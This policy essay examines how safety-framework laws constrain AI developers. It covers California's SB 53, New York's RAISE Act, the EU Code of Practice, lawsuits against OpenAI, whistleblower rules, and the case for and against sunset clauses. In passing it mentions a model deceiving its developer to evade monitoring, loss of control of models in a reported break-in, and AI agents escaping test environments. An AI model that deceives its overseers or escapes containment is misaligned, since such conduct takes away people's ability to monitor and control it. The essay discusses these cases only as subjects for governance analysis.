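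A company can lawfully delete a pause promise, even shortly before a model would have triggered it. It would first have to decide whether the deletion is a material modification. The law does not define that term (DLA Piper, 2025), but a company would struggle to present the end of a pause promise as a minor edit. It would then have to publish the new text with its reasons, but it would not need anyone's permission. The law requires only that the reasons not be false or misleading, so a company could write that its competitors had refused to stop, if that were true. From then on, it would have to comply only with the new text.

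The 30 days seem to run from the date of the change, so the public may get no advance notice. A company could amend its framework on 1 March, resume training on 2 March and publish the amendment on 31 March. Resuming training would break the law if the old framework still applied until publication, but the act does not settle whether it does. If it doesn't, people could spend most of March relying on a commitment the company had already dropped.

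The notice requirement still makes a rollback harder to hide. If Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance had been part of an SB 53 framework, the company would have had to give reasons for deleting it. But the requirement does little to deter a company that is willing to defend a weaker policy in public, as Anthropic was in February 2026.

### New York's law and the EU's code

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a limit that a company could not have removed by editing its own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that legislators amend it, and the final version of March 2026 dropped the prohibition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the final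 law closely tracks California's SB 53 in many respects.

The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In other ways New York is stricter than California. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules. The office will share enforcement with the state attorney general, according to Davis Polk. Its rules might fill gaps that California left, for example by defining a material change. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

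The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models limits revision more firmly. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most powerful models promise to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it meets them. They also promise to send the Commission's AI Office unredacted copies of their framework and every update within five business days, with a record of what changed and why.

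The EU AI Act limits how far a developer can loosen the criteria it writes for itself under the code. The code is a way to comply with the Act, which requires these developers to assess and reduce severe risks whatever their frameworks contain. If a revised framework no longer met that duty, the Commission could fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

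Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. A developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the AI Act but must find another way to show that it does.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees a weakened framework? | The public, within 30 days if the change is material | The public, under rules close to California's | The AI Office, within five business days and without redactions |
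| Can officials reject the change? | No | No express power | Yes, if the company no longer meets the AI Act's duties |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it? | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new state office | The European Commission |

### How officials and watchdogs used these duties in 2026

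The first public dispute over SB 53's requirement that companies follow their own safety frameworks came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, the watchdog that logs changes to companies' policies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The Midas Project read the framework as requiring protection against misaligned behaviour for every model with High cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant only models that could also work independently for long periods.

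California does not appear to have brought a case over the model. The dispute shows a difficulty with enforcing a policy that the company wrote itself. The company can explain what it meant by an unclear sentence, and a prosecutor then has to prove that it meant something stricter. Developers also have a reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to break.

The Hugging Face break-in in July triggered no reporting duty under SB 53, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Under the act, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend it to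 models that are still in training or evaluation. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of failing "to comply with its own internal policies" and of misleading the public about its safeguards. Bonta did not sue under SB 53. His legal claims, summarised in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), rest on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He therefore uses OpenAI's safety assurances as evidence of deception, and the suit won't directly settle whether a company can be penalised under SB 53 for breaking its published framework.

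The older laws give a prosecutor some advantages. Bonta can argue that OpenAI deceived the public, and he does not have to prove that it broke a specific sentence in its framework. He is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI could not revise a court order as it can revise its framework.

The penalties could be small. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators. If the court counted each incident as one violation by each entity, the total would be a little over $400,000. The court could instead count the number of people misled, which would produce a far larger sum.

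OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint (*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has been transparent since the break-in (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

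Private groups are trying the same approach. In November four nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can do that.

### Why companies keep two frameworks

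SB 53 made it riskier for a company to put ambitious promises in its framework. A company that promises ten safeguards and delivers nine has broken the law, while a competitor that promises five and delivers all five has complied, so a cautious lawyer would advise the first company to promise less.

Companies can avoid this choice by publishing two documents. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. A company can put what it is confident it will do in the legal document and goals it might miss in the voluntary one. This could make companies more open about their plans, since they can publish an uncertain goal without risking a penalty.

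Voluntary promises are easier to weaken when a company keeps them in a separate document from the one SB 53 covers. If a pause promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the company can argue that SB 53 does not require it to keep the promise or publish its reasons for deleting it. Readers may assume that the state law covers a company's best-known safety policy when it actually covers a less familiar document with fewer promises.

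That argument might not succeed. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A detailed voluntary policy fits that definition too, whatever the company calls it. The law's ban on false and misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also has no exception for voluntary documents. If a company falsely claimed in its voluntary policy that it monitored every training run, the attorney general could plausibly sue. But a sincere promise that the company later withdraws was not false when the company made it, so the ban does more to keep descriptions of current practice accurate than to hold companies to their promises.

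### Anthropic's trust

A company can also make its policy harder to weaken by giving someone outside management a say. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they can oppose a profitable decision without losing money.

The trust must approve any Risk Report that relies partly on competitors' models also being dangerous, which is its strongest power over these reports. A manager who wants to use a competitor's carelessness as an excuse must therefore persuade trustees who have no financial stake in the decision. But the trustees rely largely on information from the company, and their power to approve these reports does not let them decide on every release.

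The trust has less formal power over the policy itself, since the board only has to consult it before amending the text. The trustees may have agreed with withdrawing the pause promise, or they may have objected privately and chosen not to try to replace directors over it. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

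Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that would have placed relatively little burden on Anthropic, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability, or guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. A company can leave a policy's wording unchanged while moving the people who carry it out to other work, and a staffing minimum would make this easier to detect.

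### What staff can report

Employees are often the first to know that a company has stopped running a test. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and violations. The company must send the reporting employee monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the report accuses. The act also prohibits retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

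These whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who notices a missing safeguard has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

The law protects employees who report a violation more clearly than those who object to a lawful rollback. If a company secretly skips a test that its framework requires, a covered employee can report it to the attorney general. If managers only plan to delete the test from the framework, nobody has broken the law yet. To be protected, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. That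 is much harder to establish than a missed test.

Anthropic has its own anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and an outside party checks each year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. Both can only detect breaches of rules that are in the policy, so they became less useful for enforcing a pause once Anthropic removed its promise to pause. They can still reveal whether Anthropic writes its Risk Reports and obtains approvals as the policy requires.

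### What METR could see inside Anthropic

Someone who reads only a finished safety report sees only the evidence the company chose to include. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a time, with access to internal data, systems and staff. The evaluator can ask for results that the report left out and check whether staff follow the company's written procedures.

METR's reviews of Anthropic in November 2026 are the clearest example of what such access can add. METR concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. Anthropic had far more evidence than any outsider when it wrote the report, so a lack of information does not easily explain the difference. Judging the pace of research depends on many choices, such as which tasks to measure and which earlier period to compare with, and staff may honestly make choices that favour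 a reassuring answer. METR could make those choices again and publish a different conclusion.

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. METR's work may have influenced that decision, but the timing doesn't prove it, since Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

The redactions limited what everyone else could learn. METR's range for the acceleration extends well above and below the doubling that Anthropic uses as its threshold. A reader who wants to know whether the true figure is closer to 1.5 or 2.5 needs the evidence that Anthropic removed. Anthropic plausibly made the redactions to avoid helping its competitors, which may even serve safety. But outsiders can't tell which redactions that required, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

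Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing the details, for example by letting a second evaluator or a government office check the same evidence. SB 53 is a partial model for this. A developer that redacts a document required by the law must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An attorney general who later suspects that the company hid a violation then has a full version to request. A voluntary review by an outside evaluator does not automatically carry these requirements.

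METR also had access only because Anthropic agreed to it. A company can decline the next review, narrow its terms or choose a more sympathetic evaluator, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid needless conflict. Officials with legal powers do not need the company's consent, but they may learn less. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An evaluator with a legal right to enter and to report privately to a regulator would have the advantages of both.

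### What companies tell investors

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over its registration statement, the document it files before selling shares to the public, if the document contains a materially false statement or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Investors generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so their lawyers also have a reason to check what the company says.

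Investors' claims can be far larger than a penalty under California's SB 53. Suppose investors buy $10 billion of shares, and the price falls 10% when they learn that the company concealed a serious safety problem. They lose $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. Investors can also sue without waiting for an attorney general to act.

Securities law gives a company a reason to disclose bad news that its safety policy may discourage it from admitting. Under a safety policy, admitting that a model has crossed a threshold can oblige the company to pause or buy expensive security. In a registration statement, warning about a danger early reduces the company's legal risk. This may help explain why Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold without waiting for proof from its current models. But its policy no longer called for a pause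 at that threshold, so the admission also had milder consequences than it would have had under the 2025 version.

Liability to investors does little to prevent a rollback that the company discloses. A company can warn in its filing that it may change its safety policies at any time, and shareholders who bought after reading this would find it hard to complain if it does. The law also protects buyers of shares, not people a model might harm. If weakening a safeguard would raise profits and the danger falls mainly on the public, disclosing the change accurately could even make the shares more attractive.

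## When an expiry date helps learning and when it helps rollback

California's SB 53 has no end date, but a federal law on the same subject might have one. In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan announced a draft bill that would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and have licensed outside auditors check them. The bill would also override state laws on AI development. All of this would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato approved of much of the draft but suggested the expiry date might be its greatest problem, because Congress would build a complex system and then leave its survival to "volatile political winds".

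### The case for an end date

Dickinson and Frazier believe that legislators are far more likely to go wrong by regulating AI too early than too late. One of their examples is the compute threshold. Legislators in California and New York used training computation as a proxy for a model's danger, hoping to cover only the largest models. But developers keep using more computation, so many more models cross the threshold. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that a threshold can also come to cover too few models. Better training methods let developers build capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model may fall below it.

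Outdated rules are hard to remove, partly because companies reorganise around them and people who sell compliance services have a reason to defend them. Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* gives the example of a law Congress passed after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, which required auditors to vouch for companies' internal financial controls. It took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies, despite wide agreement that the law had problems.

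Like Gersen, Romano expects legislators to know more at the second decision, especially about financial laws, which they usually write in a crisis before anyone understands its causes. Romano and Levin, in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, add that financial markets keep innovating while crisis laws stay the same. An AI law that Congress passed in response to the 2026 break-ins could have the same weakness.

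An end date also gives a law's supporters a reason to collect evidence. If a law requiring developers to document their tests is permanent, nobody has to find out whether the documents make anyone safer. But if the law expires in four years, a regulator that needs it renewed has to look for cases in which it led a developer to fix a problem.

The most favourable statistics come from US states. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the economist Ryan Quandt describes a study he wrote with Tanner Jones, using about 60 years of data. The study found that adopting sunset laws was associated with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. That is implausibly large for laws whose best-known result was to close some small licensing boards, and the estimate fell considerably when Quandt and Jones excluded states that lacked a good comparison. Output figures also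 can't show whether a state lost useful safety rules, because preventing a rare disaster adds little to output in an ordinary year.

Supporters of sunset clauses also expect them to win over opponents. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested this by asking 1,639 US adults about proposed laws on drug overdoses or the health of people with Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. Some versions of each law had no end date, some had a fixed one, and some would expire depending on the results of an evaluation. The end dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants were not legislators and the laws were not about AI, but the result suggests that sponsors who give up a safety rule's permanence to win votes may not get them.

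### The case against an end date

Legislators can learn from an end date only if useful evidence arrives before it. Suppose a serious AI disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and that a new rule halves this to 1% if it works. Legislators start out 70% confident that it works, and four years pass without a disaster. That outcome is 96% likely if the rule works and 92% likely if it doesn't, so their confidence should rise only to 71%. Even 50 disaster-free years would raise it only to about 80%.

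The rule's costs are much easier to see than its benefits. Companies can show legislators what they spent on staff and tests, while supporters can't point to a disaster that didn't happen. If a disaster does happen after the rule lapses, legislators will know more about the rule's value, but too late to prevent that disaster.

The companies that bear those costs are also better organised than the public. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, describes a cycle in financial regulation: a crisis lets ambitious politicians organise the many people a reform would protect, but after the crisis fades, the regulated firms regain their influence, officials enforce the law half-heartedly and legislators eventually weaken it. Coffee calls the prevention of system-wide crashes a "political orphan", because even investors' usual representatives may side with the industry if stricter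 rules would reduce lending and employment. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes the industry's response to reform as "a death by a thousand cuts". An expiry date would let the industry get rid of the whole law at once.

Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers are organised too, and that businesses often disagree with one another. That is partly true of AI. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the July break-in, and a developer that already publishes a safety framework loses little if the law keeps requiring one. But in New York, unions defended limits on replacing workers, while the legislature repealed impact assessments, which no comparable group defended.

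Romano also argues that if an industry does control its regulators, a public review in Congress is harder to manipulate than technical rule-making that few people follow. This is a good argument for reviews but a weaker one for expiry, because a law can lapse without a hearing or a vote.

### Comparing the two mistakes

An end date makes legislators less likely to keep a bad rule and more likely to lose a good one. Let *p* be the chance that a rule is good, *B* the loss if a good rule ends, and *C* the cost of keeping a bad one. Adding an end date pays if:

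(1 − *p*) × *C* × (extra share of bad rules removed) > *p* × *B* × (extra share of good rules lost)

"Extra" means compared with the same rules without an end date. Suppose that 10% of bad rules would end if they were permanent and 70% if they were temporary, a difference of 60 percentage points. For good rules the figures are 5% and 30%, a difference of 25 points. If *p* is 0.7 and both *B* and *C* are 10, the left side is 0.3 × 10 × 0.60 = 1.8 and the right side is 0.7 × 10 × 0.25 = 1.75, so the end date does slightly more good than harm. If *B* is 100, because a good rule helps to prevent a catastrophe, the right side becomes 17.5 and the end date does almost ten times as much harm as good.

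Suppose legislators learn nothing from the review before renewal, so an end date removes good and bad rules at the same extra rate. The two shares cancel, and the end date helps only if (1 − *p*) × *C* is greater than *p* × *B*. In that case the rule's expected cost exceeds its expected benefit, and legislators should not have passed it. An end date can therefore improve on a rule worth passing only if the renewal process removes bad rules at a higher rate than good ones. In the first example, the extra share of bad rules removed has to be at least 2.3 times the extra share of good rules lost. With *B* at 100, it has to be at least 23 times.

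For a rule against catastrophes, *B* is the least certain input because it depends on how likely a disaster is and how much the rule reduces that chance. Legislators also have little basis for estimating *p* when a rule is new. They can estimate part of *C* from what companies spend on compliance, but the value of products that the rule delayed or prevented is harder to estimate. Past laws give some idea of how often temporary rules end, but nobody seems to have sorted the expired ones by whether they should have expired.

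Some losses are also permanent. In a comment on how US agencies weigh costs and benefits, the Institute for Law & AI, where Weil's co-authors work, argued that preserving the options of future generations has immense value. Legislators can repeal a bad rule late and prevent further harm, but they can't undo a catastrophe by restoring a lapsed rule. A supporter of sunset clauses could reply that if a bad rule delays a medical discovery, the resulting deaths are permanent too. That is a reason to include those deaths in *C*.

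Ending a good rule does less harm if other laws still protect people. Dickinson and Frazier prefer to rely mainly on ordinary liability, under which courts can hold a company responsible for a defective product even if no legislature predicted the harm. Weil and colleagues also favour liability because it adjusts to the harm that occurs, but they want it alongside disclosure and outside evaluation. A company can't pay damages greater than its assets and insurance, so the threat of a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a rule meant to prevent the largest disasters.

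An end date therefore suits a rule whose effects appear often and soon, such as a duty to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Officials can check within a year or two whether companies comply and whether customers notice.

### Designing the review

Legislators have to decide who will evaluate the law. Frazier suggests that university centres for AI law could provide independent assessments. But academics can't make a company hand over its test results, so the law would have to give them access.

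Under the draft federal bill, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors, receive their reports and brief Congress on the serious risks and incidents that companies report. The centre's legal basis would expire on the same three-year schedule. Its staff would know more about the rules than almost anyone else in government, but their jobs could depend on renewal. Congress could use the centre's data but ask a body with less at stake, such as its own Government Accountability Office, to judge whether the rules had worked.

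Evaluators also need data from before the rule starts so that they can compare it with the results. The law professor Thibault Schrepel proposes building "sensors" into AI law in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). These would include a requirement for companies to report data that computers can read and combine.

Near misses can provide evidence much faster than disasters. If a rule cuts the number of times AI agents escape from test environments from ten a year to five, evaluators should see about 20 escapes in four years instead of 40. But a reporting rule also makes companies count more carefully, so reported incidents may rise only because a company has become more open. Evaluators would need to know how thoroughly each company looked for incidents.

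There are also too few leading developers for reliable statistics, so evaluators would have to study individual decisions. For a testing rule, they could ask how often a required test led a company to delay a model or add a safeguard, and whether the company would have run the test anyway.

Romano wants legislators to write the review criteria into the original law, because otherwise the review may become a formality. For the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, the criteria could include whether banks had become safer and whether the benefits outweighed the costs. Dickinson and Frazier would also specify in advance which findings should lead to revision or repeal. France's video surveillance trial had an independent evaluation, but supporters could still treat the mixed results as a reason for more testing.

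*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) likewise recommends explicit criteria for changing one's mind and continuous monitoring. But fixed criteria can become as outdated as the rule they are meant to judge. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues for open-ended standards, which let regulators respond to information that legislators did not anticipate. Legislators could combine the two approaches by setting the question in advance and letting evaluators choose the measurements. The question could be, for example, whether required testing leads developers to find and fix dangerous abilities before release.

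Legislators also need to decide what happens if the evidence is inconclusive, which is likely for a rule against rare disasters. Underhill and Ayres discuss conditional sunset clauses, under which a law ends unless an evaluation finds it effective. In one version, a favourable finding keeps the law in force automatically. In the other, it only allows the legislature to renew the law, so inaction still ends it. An inconclusive finding ends the law in both versions. For a catastrophic risk, legislators could reverse the condition so that the law continues unless the evaluation shows it doesn't work.

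### How long the term should be

A commentary in The Fulcrum gives a two-year term as an example of a sunset clause for AI law. Short terms are appealing because AI companies' rules can change quickly. Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy in 34 months, so a three-year law that took effect with the first version would still have been in its first term when the ninth came out.

But a term short enough to keep up with AI may be too short to produce evidence. Under the draft federal bill, audits would begin a year after enactment and take place every six months. If evaluators needed six months to write a report and Congress needed another six to act on it, they could use only the audits from months 12, 18 and 24 in a three-year term, and only the first of those in a two-year term.

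Legislators could avoid this conflict by setting different schedules for different parts of a law. Officials might review technical details every year, while the basic duty to test models could last ten years or have no end date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws on aviation certification, proposes that AI governance documents specify the events that require a new review, the maximum interval between reviews and the person responsible for starting one. For example, a regulator might have to review a testing rule when models gain a new dangerous ability, or after two years if that doesn't happen. Anthropic's first policy scheduled its model tests in a similar way.

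The timing of the expiry date also matters. CISA 2015 was due to expire on the last day of the federal budget year and lapsed during a government shutdown. The end of May in an odd-numbered year would be safer for a US federal law, because a new Congress would have had almost five months to work, the next budget deadline would be four months away, and the next federal election would be more than a year off. A state would need a different date, since many legislatures meet for only a few months a year.

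A better expiry date doesn't guarantee a vote on renewal. Congress has sometimes agreed in advance to vote on trade agreements within a fixed period and without amendments, and it could do the same for renewals. That would stop a committee chair from blocking a renewal or attaching unrelated demands to it, and if the law expired, voters would know who had opposed renewing it. Either chamber could still change these rules later.

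Frazier also lists the voting threshold for renewal as a design choice. A supermajority requirement would remove more bad rules but make it easier to block the renewal of good ones. The Archbridge Institute's advice involves the same trade-off. Quandt wants legislators to avoid automatic extensions and make renewal procedurally difficult, so that agencies take the threat of expiry seriously. This makes sense for a board that licenses a harmless occupation, but it is dangerous for a rule whose loss could contribute to a catastrophe.

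### Alternatives to a fixed end date

Legislators can plan for revision without making the whole law expire.

| Design | If the legislature does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Good rules can lapse through inaction |
| Review clause | The rule continues | Officials can ignore the review |
| Extension unless a regulator finds the rule unnecessary | The rule continues until the regulator makes that finding | Companies may put pressure on the regulator |
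| Expiry once a replacement is in force | The rule continues until then | The replacement may be weaker or may later end |
| Power to update technical thresholds | Officials can still adjust whom the rule covers | Officials may lack expertise or misuse the power |

A review clause removes fewer bad rules than a sunset clause but also puts fewer good ones at risk. Suppose it removes 15 percentage points more of the bad rules, and 2 points more of the good ones, than having no clause would. With the earlier figures and *B* at 10, the gain is 0.45 and the loss is 0.14, for a net gain of 0.31, compared with 0.05 for the sunset clause. With *B* at 100, both clauses do more harm than good, with a net loss of 0.95 for the review clause and 15.7 for the sunset clause.

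These illustrative figures assume that officials act on some reviews, but often they don't. A law could require the government to publish a response to each recommendation within a few months. Schrepel, who considers the EU AI Act's yearly reviews too limited, would go further and set thresholds that force a revision, such as a certain number of reported incidents or a certain compliance cost for small companies. A threshold based on incidents would give companies a reason to influence the count, so inspectors would need to verify the reports.

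Legislators can also leave the renewal decision to a regulator. In 1992 the US Congress banned certain exclusive deals between cable companies and the television channels they owned. The ban was due to end after ten years unless the Federal Communications Commission found that it was still necessary. The commission extended it in 2002 and 2007, then let it expire in 2012. Legislators could reverse this default for an AI safety duty, so that it stays in force unless the regulator finds it unnecessary. The regulator would have to give reasons, which opponents could challenge in court, whereas nobody can normally sue a legislature for failing to renew a law.

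A rule that ends only when a replacement takes effect avoids a gap in protection, as long as the replacement is equally strong and lasts. The rule should name someone to judge the replacement and should come back into force if the replacement ends, neither of which the 2023 White House commitments provided for.

The draft federal bill includes part of this protection. Its override of state AI laws would expire along with the federal duties, so the state laws could apply again if the states had kept them. Developers that want to avoid dozens of different state rules would therefore have a reason to support renewal. But a later Congress could renew the override alone and let the duties lapse.

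The power to update thresholds most directly addresses Dickinson and Frazier's complaint about compute, because officials can correct an outdated number without putting the rest of the law at risk. Weil and colleagues identify three obstacles: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law to products they didn't mean to cover, and agencies may lack the knowledge to choose a good threshold. They recommend a predictable review schedule, a named agency with enough staff and data, and a purpose clause that limits the agency's power, for example to covering only the most advanced models and those that substantially increase a specified danger.

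California's SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had no such updating power in its final version except to adjust for inflation. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can itself change the compute threshold in the EU AI Act unless Parliament or the member states object, although Schrepel considers this kind of procedure slow and often politicised. Regulators could use such a power to weaken a law by raising the threshold until the law covered almost no models, so a purpose clause should specify which models the law must always cover as well as which it may not cover.
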